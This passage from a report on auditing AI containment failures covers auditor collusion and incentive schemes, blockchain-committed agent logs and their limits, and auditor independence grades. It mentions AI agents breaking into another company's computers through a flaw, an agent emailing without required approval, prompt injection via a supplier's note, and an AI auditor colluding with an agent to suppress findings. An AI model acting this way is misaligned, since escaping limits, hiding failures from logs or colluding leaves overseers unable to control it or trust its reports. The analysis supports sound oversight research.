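The companies' demands for editorial control seem to have softened. Reuters' sources said both were seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

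Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse access. Inspectors already examine nuclear systems and aircraft, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. But granting access doesn't settle what an inspector may publish, and details that show how dangerous a model is could also help a competitor.

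Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the full version could check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or concealed a containment failure, but it would not learn about a failure that the auditor had left out of both versions.

### The White House accord and proposed laws

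The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29 does little to change who chooses or pays auditors. It is voluntary and calls on companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Reuters notes that the one-page document does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could apparently comply by hiring an auditor that it chooses and pays itself.

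Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, told the New York Times that companies should have to report containment failures. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight. If reporting were mandatory, the principal would have grounds to punish an operator for staying silent, but would still need a way to discover unreported failures.

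California's bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a regulator exclude a corrupt auditor once someone had exposed it.

The companies are also trying to shape new laws. By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on slowing AI development. Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #197* as a five-part plan for legislation.

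### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Accenture's business with Anthropic is public, but disclosure alone doesn't remove Accenture's incentive to protect that business.

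Other proposals focus on how evaluators should work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. If the claims were also public, readers could see if an evaluator had skipped one.

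Bova and colleagues propose a bigger change to how auditors are paid, in which the government can take back the pay of an auditor who missed something it should have caught, without having to prove corruption. In their model, a careful inspection costs an auditor 1 more than a worthless one, so any payment above 1 makes careful inspection worthwhile. Their simulations use a payment of 1.2.

These figures depend on the government finding out about every failure that a careless auditor misses. If it learned of only one in twenty, the payment would have to exceed 20. Bova and colleagues recognise that their scheme needs a government with a strong capacity to monitor the AI market.

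The scheme has the same problem with an auditor who has already found a failure. In the running example, the reward and expected penalties fall 4 short of making collusion unprofitable. If the principal could also withdraw a payment from an auditor who was caught staying silent, that payment would have to be 80 to close the gap. The weaker version of the back-checks described above raises the probability of exposure to 0.145, and a payment of about 1.4 would then be enough.

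No AI company's current arrangement combines these features. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and METR takes no fee that anyone could withdraw. A shared fund would need someone other than the AI companies to choose the auditors, check their work and decide when to take money back. If the companies controlled those decisions, pooling the money would make little difference.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a handful of groups currently evaluate the most advanced AI models, so an operator would soon get the same auditor again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. If the operator could neither extend the assignment nor end it early, it could not offer the auditor a renewal in return for silence.

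## What can records on a blockchain prove about containment?

Records on a blockchain can prove that a containment failure happened, but not that none did. Once an operator has published the hash of a log, nobody can change the log undetected. But the operator decides what goes into the log, so an operator and auditor who want to hide a failure can leave it out instead of deleting it later.

On-chain monitoring can mean watching the transactions an AI system makes on a public blockchain, such as cryptocurrency payments for computing power. It can also mean checking a log of the system's other activity against hashes the operator has published on a blockchain.

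### Payments that an AI system makes itself

A cryptocurrency payment is made by recording it on the blockchain, so the operator can't leave it out of the record or delete it. If an agent may spend at most 100 a day from one wallet and may pay only approved addresses, anyone who knows the wallet's address can check both limits without help from the operator or the auditor.

This works only for wallets that people already link to the agent. A blockchain address carries no name, and an agent that can create one wallet can create another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, describes how analysts link addresses by comparing amounts, timing and payment habits. Many recent methods train neural networks on the pattern of who paid whom. Others try to find the internet address behind a payment by tracking how the payment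 message spreads between the network's computers.

There is little evidence about how well these methods would identify AI agents. In one trial that Allen and colleagues cite, neural networks that used payment patterns detected money laundering better than the other methods tested, but the payments were synthetic. According to the survey, there is also no known direct comparison between two leading designs for identifying account holders.

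Payments are harder to trace when they pass through a mixer, a service that pools many users' money to hide who paid whom. Payment channels let two parties exchange many payments while using the blockchain only occasionally, so it doesn't record every payment. Financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, so an agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency might never deal with a business that checks identities. When analysts do trace a payment, they may still be able to get it frozen, because Circle and Tether can freeze the widely used dollar-backed tokens they issue.

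A containment failure need not involve a payment. An AI system can break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, without making a blockchain transaction. The operator has to keep a log to cover such events.

### How an operator publishes the fingerprint of a log

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that records an AI agent's actions and publishes a commitment to them. A commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it, so whoever made the commitment can't later substitute something else. The system works as follows:

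1. When the agent uses a tool, recording software notes what the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It can encrypt these details and store them separately, and it puts their hash in a log entry.
2. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, as blocks do in a blockchain. This hash chain fixes the order of the entries.
3. After a set number of entries, such as 100, the software hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root.
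4. The software combines the root with the hash it published for the previous batch and sends the result to a smart contract. In symbols, R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_t−1), where H is the hash function, M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and ‖ means that the two values are joined together. The published hash R_t is only 32 bytes long.
5. The operator can later prove that a batch included a particular entry by disclosing the entry and a few other hashes from the tree.

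The proof needs seven extra hashes for a batch of 100 entries and only 20 for a batch of a million. The operator can also give an auditor a key that decrypts only one entry, which protects trade secrets in the rest of the log.

### A log with five entries

Suppose a log contains these invented entries:

| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts its task |
| 2 | The agent asks an internal service for a software package |
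| 3 | The agent connects to a computer on the internet |
| 4 | The agent runs a test |
| 5 | The agent finishes its task |

Let L1 to L5 be the hashes of the five entries. The number of entries isn't a power of two, so the software repeats the last hash to fill the tree:

A = H(L1 ‖ L2), B = H(L3 ‖ L4), C = H(L5 ‖ L5)

D = H(A ‖ B), E = H(C ‖ C)

M = H(D ‖ E)

To prove that the log included entry 3, the operator discloses that entry along with L4, A and E. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get L3, then combines L3 with L4 to get B, A with B to get D, and D with E to get M. If M and the previous published hash together produce the hash on the blockchain, entry 3 was in the log when the operator published that hash.

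Suppose the operator deletes entry 3 after publication. It can repair the hash chain by recalculating the hashes of the later entries, but the four remaining entries give a different root from the one on the blockchain. Anyone who receives the shortened log can therefore detect the deletion.

If the operator never records the internet connection, the log has four entries from the beginning. The operator numbers them 1 to 4 and publishes their root. Every later check succeeds because these are exactly the entries the operator committed to.

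### Unaltered, complete and true

Let X be the events that a log should cover, P the log as published, and N the log as it is now.

- The log is unaltered if N is the same as P.
- It is complete if every event in X has an entry in N.
- It is true if every entry in N correctly describes an event in X.

The blockchain check compares N with the published hash of P. The calculation does not use the events in X, so the result would be the same whatever the AI system had done. The check can therefore show only that the log is unaltered.

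| What the operator does about the internet connection | Unaltered | Complete | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records it and later deletes the entry | No | No | Yes |
| Never records it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Records it as a connection to an approved internal service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records it and later corrects a wrong time | No | Yes | Yes |

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. An international auditing standard separates "occurrence", whether the recorded events happened, from "completeness", whether the record includes every event (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

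An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The framework therefore measures how many relevant actions appear in a log separately from how much detail each entry preserves. In the five-entry log, an entry that recorded an internet connection but not its destination might not show whether the agent had broken its limits.

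Cryptographic signatures don't guarantee truth either. Allen and colleagues point out that someone can display an AI-generated image on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature will be valid, and a blockchain will preserve the misleading claim that the image is an ordinary photograph.

Zhao proposes a rule for judging claims such as "every action in March stayed within the limits". One authenticated violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Without either a violation or this full evidence, the claim is undecidable. A published log can provide evidence of a violation, but it can't establish that every relevant action was recorded.

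### What the recorder costs and catches

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by tampering with artificial logs of 10,000 entries. They made each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows the share of changes each version of the system detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Hash chain and Merkle tree | Hashes also on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
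| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught those changes, as long as the tamperer couldn't also replace the stored hashes. When there were two versions, each was consistent with itself, so only the blockchain revealed that both existed.

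These results confirm that the software does what the mathematics predicts. They don't measure how often it would catch a dishonest operator, because no test involved an event that never reached the recorder. The designers explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They also assume that an attacker takes over the agent's computer at some point, after which nobody can trust new entries, whereas a dishonest operator controls the computer from the start.

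A hash chain without outside publication would give even less protection against the operator. For example, *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, keeps its log and the software that checks the log under the same control. Someone with that control could rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the chain. They could also delete the latest entries, because a shortened chain is still valid. To detect either change, another party has to hold the latest hash and, for a shortened log, the number of entries.

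Publishing the hashes is cheap on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. Publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 there, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees, so actual costs would vary. The complete recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with about 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272.

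Smaller batches leave less time to alter the log before its hash becomes public. If an agent generates one entry a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds. A batch of ten cuts this to ten seconds but raises the layer-2 cost to $22.95.

### Fixing evidence before anyone wants to hide it

Automatic publication would be most useful when an operator doesn't yet know about a failure. Anthropic's review in July 2026, for instance, found incidents from April. If software had published hashes of the test records in April, no one could have secretly altered those records in July to hide the incidents.

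An operator and auditor could still hide a failure by leaving the log intact but showing it to nobody else. The published hash reveals nothing about the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the operator needs a separate way to store the entries and disclose them to others. If only the auditor receives them, a bribed auditor can ignore the failure, and the public will see nothing wrong on the blockchain.

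But published hashes can make an insider's evidence more convincing. An auditor or employee who secretly kept entry 3 and the three hashes in its proof could later show that the operator had logged the connection. The operator couldn't dismiss the entry as a forgery, even if it had destroyed its own log.

The principal could also choose entries at random and require the operator to disclose them. Suppose a log has 100,000 entries, 50 of which record a containment failure. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. If the principal always recognised the failure from such an entry, q in the running example would rise from 0.05 to about 0.43, well above the 0.15 that makes collusion unprofitable with a reward of 4.

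Random checks of the log can reveal only events that the operator recorded. An operator that expected these checks would have a stronger reason to keep incriminating events out of the log, for instance by disconnecting the recorder before a risky test.

### Recording what the operator leaves out

Sequence numbers are the simplest protection against missing entries. If a log jumps from entry 2 to entry 4, a reader can tell that entry 3 is missing. But an event gets no number if it never reaches the recorder, so readers have to trust the operator to send every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system uses a counter to detect missing batches, but it can't detect an event that the operator kept out of a batch.

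A network gateway, a computer that all outgoing traffic has to pass through, can record connections that the AI system's log omits. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders, and a person must approve each email in advance. The mail gateway recorded the delivery of one such email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from a chat window, which looks like approval, but the server that issues approvals has none for that email. Comparing the three records shows that the agent sent the email without the required approval.

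All three records come from the same firm, so they are independent of the agent but not of the operator. A firm that was colluding with its auditor could change them all. *Hearsay* (2026) has a similar limitation. It proposes a separate ledger of every request to an AI model and every reply, kept outside the software that runs the agent. Comparing the ledger with the agent's own record can reveal omitted or invented entries. This guards against dishonest agent software, but a dishonest operator could control the ledger as well.

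A gateway would protect better against collusion if an internet provider, a cloud company or the principal ran it. The principal would then have to trust whoever ran it and be confident that the AI system had no other way out. Other routes might be hard to rule out. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through an unknown flaw. If the operator rents its AI model from another company, that company could also keep a ledger of requests and replies.

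Protected hardware might let the operator host the gateway itself, an option Bindschaedler and colleagues leave to future work. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can run a program and produce a signed statement identifying that program. The principal could use the statement to check that the operator hadn't replaced the recording software, but would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever had reviewed the software. A stolen signing key or a connection that bypassed the gateway would still defeat the scheme.

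The signed statement identifies a program, but doesn't show that the program is safe or that it records everything it should. This is a particular problem if the operator wants to keep its code secret. Allen and colleagues describe a proposal in which an AI model inspects the code inside protected hardware and publishes only a score. They say researchers still need to find out how reliable such inspections are against code written to fool them.

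Logs kept by counterparties, the outside organisations that an AI system contacts, don't require the operator to install anything. For instance, Hugging Face could investigate the July intrusion using evidence from its own systems. The operator can't edit a counterparty's log, and would have to pay the counterparty separately to stay silent. But the counterparty has to keep adequate records, notice the activity and connect it to the operator. The counterparty won't have a record if the AI system only copies itself to another computer inside the operator's network.

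Even an unreliable comparison with counterparties' logs could deter collusion. In the running example, the comparison would have to expose just under 11 per cent of hidden failures to raise q from 0.05 to 0.15, if it worked independently of the other ways a failure might come to light.

The principal can also require an entry every minute, even if nothing happens, so that switching off the recorder leaves a gap. Publishing a day's 1,440 hashes would cost about $3.30 on a layer-2 network, or about $9,900 on Ethereum, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume. Somebody would have to watch for late entries and decide whether an outage was genuine. Regular entries show that the recorder was running, but readers still have to trust the operator to send it the relevant events.

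Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. It doesn't require operators to publish hashes on a blockchain, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Publishing only the audits that went well

The operator can also be selective about audit reports. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which one company's AI model audits research done by another company's model. The system stores the rules, reports and verdicts in git, software that tracks changes to files using chained hashes. Neither model can write to the other's store.

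These controls apply to the AI models, not to the operator running them. Dong and Chen acknowledge that the operator could publish selectively, rewrite the history before publishing it, or repeat an audit until it passes. They say readers should understand their records only as "internally consistent as published". Publishing hashes outside the operator's control would make later changes detectable, but wouldn't reveal an unfavourable audit the operator never published.

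If audit results vary, an operator can greatly improve its chance of getting doubtful work passed by repeating the audit. If each audit has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing the work, the operator has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one pass in five attempts.

In Dong and Chen's own trial, two AI auditors reviewed ten pieces of work with no planted defects, and one blocked all ten while the other blocked none. Many of the objections came from a literal reading of an ambiguous rule, and each auditor reviewed the work only once, so the trial can't establish how often auditors disagree in general. But an operator who could choose between the two reports could have obtained either verdict.

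The trial also shows that a commitment can't prove the committed data stayed secret. Before the trial began, the researchers published a hash of the list of planted defects, which could help show that nobody had changed the list. But a configuration mistake left the list itself public too, and the hash couldn't show whether the auditors had seen it.

A principal could make selective publication harder by requiring the operator to register each audit before it starts. An abandoned audit would then leave a registration without a report. An honest auditor could refuse to start an unregistered audit, but a corrupt auditor could do a trial run in private, and the operator could then register only an audit it expected to pass.

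The principal can also decide what happens when a report is missing. In Dong and Chen's design, work can't move to the next stage without a valid, current audit record, and missing evidence counts as a problem. A regulator that applied this rule to containment could require an operator to suspend its AI system when a report was overdue. The operator would then have less to gain by withholding a report, but the rule wouldn't help if the auditor falsified it.

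### When a transparency log would do as well

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare publication on a blockchain with four alternatives:

| Method | How it works | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No outside publication | The operator keeps the log and its hashes | The operator |
| Signed digest | The operator signs each hash | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Transparency log | An organisation runs a public log that only accepts additions | The organisation running the log |
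| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the hash and the time | The service |
| Blockchain | Many computers store the hash | The network, to keep running |

"Coalition-Proof Auditing" concludes that a blockchain is useful mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral organisation to hold the hashes. If they have, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. The experiments didn't include these alternatives, so the comparison is based only on argument.

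Using a blockchain still requires agreeing in advance which smart contract holds the hashes of the operator's real log. Otherwise, the operator could maintain two logs under separate contracts and later show the principal the cleaner one. Many layer-2 networks also depend on a single organisation to order transactions. An outage there could delay publication, but it wouldn't invalidate the hashes already published.

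The organisation running a transparency log could show different versions to different people. Independent witnesses can make this harder. Each witness checks that a new version of the log extends the last version it saw, and then signs the new root. Users accept the root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are n witnesses and users require k signatures to accept a version of the log, two conflicting versions need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses have to sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. With four required signatures, at least three witnesses have to be dishonest, but the log can't advance if two are offline.

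In most audits of AI systems, the principal could choose who runs the log and who witnesses it before the audit began. A transparency log would then be as good as a blockchain at showing whether anyone had altered the records, provided that the witnesses didn't depend on the operator or auditor for money or access. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties are in different countries and there is no organisation that they both trust.

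Publishing the auditor's certificate in a transparency log would also make it harder for a smart contract to release a bribe automatically. The contract would need an oracle, a service that supplies outside information, so the operator would have to rely on another party to deliver the payment.

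## When does a second auditor expose the first?

A second auditor exposes the first if it can still find the failure and earns more by reporting it than the operator can pay for its silence. In the running example, an honest second auditor who re-examined three in ten clean certificates would be enough to deter collusion. If the operator can bribe both auditors, the principal has to send the second one far more often, impose much heavier penalties, or reward every auditor who reports. None of these measures helps when both auditors overlook a failure for the same reason.

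### A second auditor who can't be bribed

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares two kinds of auditor that shareholders can use to check on a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors never collude but are expensive. The best contract may use both, with shareholders sending the external auditor only at random.

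In an AI audit, the operator's regular auditor acts as the internal auditor, and inspectors whom the principal chooses and pays could act as the external ones. The principal needs these inspectors only when the regular auditor issues a clean certificate, because an auditor who reports a failure already has to produce evidence of it.

Suppose the principal re-audits 30 per cent of clean certificates, and the second auditor finds a hidden failure 80 per cent of the time. These audits expose 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of hidden failures. Together with the other outside evidence, they raise q from 0.05 to 1 − (0.95 × 0.76), or about 0.28. This exceeds the 0.25 that the deterrence inequality requires when the first auditor gets no reward.

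The principal has to make the random draw after the first auditor has signed. If the operator knew in advance which certificates would get a second audit, it could report honestly in those cases and pay for silence in the other 70 per cent.

As with the back-checks in Gujarat, the necessary number of second audits also depends on how much evidence is left to find.

| Chance that the second auditor finds a hidden failure | Share of clean certificates to re-audit, no reward | Share to re-audit with r = 4 |
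|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% | 21% |
| 20% | Even 100% is too few | 53% |
| 10% | Even 100% is too few | Even 100% is too few |

Random second audits can cost the principal less than rewarding the first auditor for reporting failures. If a failure happens in one year out of five, a reward of 8 costs an average of 1.6 a year. Re-auditing 26 per cent of clean certificates means about 0.21 second audits a year, which is cheaper than the reward if each audit costs less than about 7.6. If the first auditor accepts a lower annual fee in return for the reward, the saving offsets some of the reward's cost.

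Kofman and Lawarrée also warn that punishing the manager more heavily raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the running example, the punishment corresponds to G, the operator's loss from disclosure. If G rose from 10 to 15 and nothing else changed, the principal would have to re-audit 43 per cent of clean certificates instead of 26 per cent.

The operator also has to believe that the second audits will happen. If the audits work as a deterrent, they find nothing, so the principal is tempted to skip them to save money. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when a principal can't commit in advance to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even if the sanctions for fraud are very stiff.

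The principal could use a random number published after the first auditor signs to decide whether to send a second. The operator couldn't predict the number, and if the rule for using it were also public, anyone could check whether the principal had sent a second auditor when the rule required one.

### Two auditors who can both be bribed

The principal may not be able to find an auditor who never colludes, so Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, assume that the second auditor is as corruptible as the first. The principal sends both at the same time. If their reports differ, the auditor with evidence receives a reward, R, and the other pays a penalty, P. If the reports agree, each receives only the usual fee.

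The operator now has to divide its money between two auditors. In the running example it can afford 8.5 in total, or 4.25 each. The table uses R = 4 and P = 10 and gives the first auditor's payoff first.

| | Second auditor reports | Second auditor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor reports | 0, 0 | 4, −5.75 |
| First auditor stays silent | −5.75, 4 | 3.75, 3.75 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. If both stay silent, each expects to gain 3.75, which is the bribe of 4.25 minus an expected penalty of 0.5 from outside evidence. Any reward above 3.75 is enough, and the principal pays it only when the auditors disagree. A single auditor needed a reward of 8, which the principal had to pay for every reported failure.

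Kofman and Lawarrée think the main reason this arrangement isn't more common is the cost of a second audit. They also note that the principal has to stop the auditors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same parties meet repeatedly. They consider it realistic to keep auditors apart when the principal can draw on a very large pool of them. But only a few groups evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they could probably guess who else had the job.

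A binding side contract would defeat the scheme. If each auditor handed over a deposit of 1 that it would forfeit by reporting, then reporting alone would be worth 3 while joint silence would still be worth 3.75, so joint silence would become an equilibrium that both auditors preferred to honesty. The operator and the two auditors together would gain 7.5 by hiding the failure, since the principal pays no reward when both auditors report it.

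The principal can guard against this by paying r = 4 to every auditor who reports a real failure, whether or not the other one does. To hide a failure, the operator and both auditors then give up rewards of 8 and accept expected penalties of 0.05 × (30 + 10 + 10) = 2.5. Concealment costs them 10.5 in total and saves the operator 10, so no division of the money leaves all three better off.

With a third auditor on the same terms, the rewards for reporting a failure add up to 12. The group could then invent or stage a failure and profit by 2, even after the operator loses 10. The principal can avoid this by paying each auditor less as it adds auditors.

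| Number of auditors | Reward each that makes hiding a failure unprofitable | Reward each above which inventing one is profitable | Smallest total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 7 |

The last column hardly changes, and each extra auditor needs a fee. So if the operator can recruit every auditor, hiring two achieves little more than paying one a larger reward. A second auditor is more useful if some auditors would refuse any bribe. If one in five would, the operator has a 20 per cent chance of encountering such an auditor when there is one auditor and a 36 per cent chance when there are two.

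### Sending a corruptible second auditor only sometimes

To save money, the principal might send the second auditor only after some clean certificates. This worked when the second auditor was incorruptible. Kofman and Lawarrée show that it can fail completely when both auditors take bribes, no matter how large the penalty is.

In their model, the principal rewards only an auditor who exposes another's false report, and doesn't tell auditors whether they are first or second. For simplicity, this example leaves out the other outside evidence, so the operator can spend its full 10. If a second audit follows 30 per cent of clean certificates and everyone takes bribes, an auditor who is hired has a 77 per cent chance of being first. An auditor who refuses the bribe earns the reward of 4 only if they are second, so refusing is worth 0.92 on average. The operator can pay up to 7.69 per auditor,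 because it usually has to bribe only one.

Raising the reward to 10 would increase the smallest acceptable bribe only to 2.31. Any reward above 10 that was large enough to work would also make inventing failures profitable. A heavier penalty would have no effect, because auditors who expect each other to take bribes don't expect to be exposed.

Telling the second auditor its position doesn't solve the problem either. It then knows that the first auditor lied and that reporting will earn the reward, so it demands a bribe at least as large. The operator can pay this and still profit. The first auditor expects the second to accept, so it agrees to stay silent for a very small bribe.

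The solution is to tell the second auditor its position only some of the time, without letting the operator know when. An auditor who knows it is second will refuse a bribe smaller than the reward, and the operator can't afford to offer every auditor that much. The first auditor therefore runs a real risk of exposure, so penalties begin to have an effect.

This still requires strong incentives. If the principal re-audits 30 per cent of clean certificates and tells half of the second auditors their position, a reward of 9 deters collusion only if the penalty on a dishonest auditor is about 48. With the example's penalty of 10 and a reward of 8, the principal could deter collusion by re-auditing 80 per cent of certificates. With an incorruptible auditor, re-auditing 26 per cent was enough, without any reward.

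Kofman and Lawarrée suggest their scheme for organisations that can't easily admit outsiders, such as the US tax agency, where confidentiality law limits who may see a tax return. AI companies have similar concerns about their trade secrets. The principal could choose both auditors from a small group with permission to see the same material, but they would probably know each other.

### How a storage network audits its auditors

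Shelby, a file storage network designed by the blockchain companies Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto, combines many corruptible auditors with occasional checks that bribes cannot influence. Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025) examine its incentives in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*. Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs, and Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which invests in Aptos.

The companies that store the files also audit each other:

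1. The network divides each file into pieces and gives them to different storage providers. Each provider publishes a commitment to its pieces on a blockchain.
2. A public random number selects pieces to check. The provider holding a selected piece has to send the other providers a short proof that it still has it.
3. Each of the others reports whether it received a valid proof. The provider passes if more than half report that it did, and its pay for storage depends on how many checks it passes.
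4. An auditor earns a fee for every pass it reports. A program on the blockchain picks a few of these reports at random and asks the auditor for the proof it received. An auditor who can't supply a valid proof pays a penalty.

The fee gives auditors a reason to pass everyone. Crystal and colleagues prove that without the random inspections in step 4, there is only one equilibrium in which providers don't randomise. In it, nobody stores anything or audits anyone, and everybody reports that all the checks succeeded.

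Random inspections make honesty the only equilibrium if the payments cover the costs of storing and auditing and the penalty T is large enough:

T ≥ a(1 − s)/s + c/(εs).

Here a is the fee for reporting a pass, c is the cost of an audit, s is the probability that the program inspects a report, and ε is the probability that an honest provider accidentally sends a faulty proof. The first term discourages auditors from reporting a pass when they know the proof is missing or invalid. The second gives them a reason to check proofs, because an auditor who passes everyone without checking is at risk only when a proof happens to be bad.

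This makes laziness hard to deter when failures are rare. Crystal and colleagues estimate, from conversations with Shelby's engineers, that an audit costs $0.0000001, pays $0.0000005 and has a one-in-5,000 chance of inspection. If one proof in a hundred is faulty, the formula gives a penalty of about 5 cents. It gives about $500 if one in a million is faulty, and about $5,000 if one in ten million is. They assume a penalty of about $1,000, which would be too small in the last case.

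An AI auditor faces the same temptation if containment failures are rare, because it can issue a clean certificate without doing the audit and will usually be right. An AI audit also costs far more than checking a proof of storage, so the auditor saves more by skipping it.

### What colluding storage providers can gain

Crystal and colleagues prove three results about coalitions that contain fewer than half of the providers. For all three, they assume that the penalties and payments meet the conditions above.

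Even if the members of a coalition can bind each other to a plan, they still have to store their data, because the honest majority would report them if they didn't. They can only save the cost of auditing each other, so their combined gain is at most the number of members squared times the cost of an audit. If 40 providers out of 100 colluded, they would save at most 1,600 × $0.0000001, or $0.00016, per round.

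If the coalition's members can't make binding agreements, they can't all gain by changing their behaviour together. An auditor who skips a check depends on its partner to supply the missing proof if there is an inspection, and the partner has no definite reason to do so. Honest behaviour is then a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense, but only against coalitions of this size.

The third result concerns an improvement that Crystal and colleagues propose, in which each auditor would publish with its report a commitment to the proofs it had received. A colluding auditor could no longer use a proof it got from its partner after learning of an inspection, because that proof wouldn't match the commitment. Honesty would then be a strong equilibrium even if the members could bind each other.

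The theorems don't cover a coalition of half the providers or more, because it could outvote or block the honest ones. The theorems also assume that every provider acts independently at the start. One company running sixty of a hundred providers under different names would control a majority while appearing to be sixty small firms. Shelby requires deposits to make this expensive, but the analysis doesn't calculate how large they need to be.

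With only one auditor, there is no honest majority to protect the result. Even with three, the theorems would apply only if the operator could recruit no more than one of them.

### Why past failures are harder to recheck

A later inspector can check directly whether stored data exists and exactly matches the provider's commitment. Once a containment failure is over, however, the inspector may have only logs, and these may be incomplete.

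Clean certificates are also harder to check than Shelby's passes. A Shelby auditor who reports a pass can show a proof that the data is there. An AI auditor who issues a clean certificate claims that no containment failure happened, and no similar proof exists for that claim. An inspector who picks a clean certificate at random therefore can't just ask the auditor for the proof, as happens in Shelby.

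The principal could still borrow the commitments by requiring an auditor, when it signs the certificate, to publish a hash of the logs and notes it examined. The principal could later ask to see some of them. This would make it risky for an auditor to accept money for skipping the inspection, because it couldn't create convincing working papers afterwards. But the commitment wouldn't reveal a failure that the operator left out of the logs.

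Like back-checks, Shelby's approach would work better for lasting faults, which a second auditor could test directly if the operator didn't have time to fix them first.

### Grading how independent an auditor is

Two auditors can work for different firms and still depend on the same AI model or the same logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol that grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

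- Control concerns who appoints and pays the auditor. A system reviewed by its own operators gets 0, and an audit by an outside firm that the operator pays gets 2. A grade of 3 requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor and guarantee its access. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this "principal independence".
- Substrate means the technical components that an AI system depends on, including its underlying model, tools and safeguards. An AI auditor gets 0 if it shares all of these with the system it audits. For 3, it has to share no trained component with that system, or rely on fixed checks that anyone can repeat.
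- Evidence concerns who could have changed the records without detection. The AI system's own account gets 0, ordinary logs get 1, and signed logs with outside witnesses get 2. Records from protected hardware get 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants a false certificate can attack the weakest part. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the protocol limits the substrate grade to 1.

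Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scales to an invented AI agent that checks a company's invoices, and consider four faults. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note can stop the agent from reporting a problem. The agent can miss a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. An operator can rewrite the log afterwards. The agent and an AI auditor can secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

The next table gives the probability that an audit finds and reports each fault after the agent has missed it. The grades are in the order control, substrate, evidence.

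| Arrangement | Grades | Hidden instructions | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
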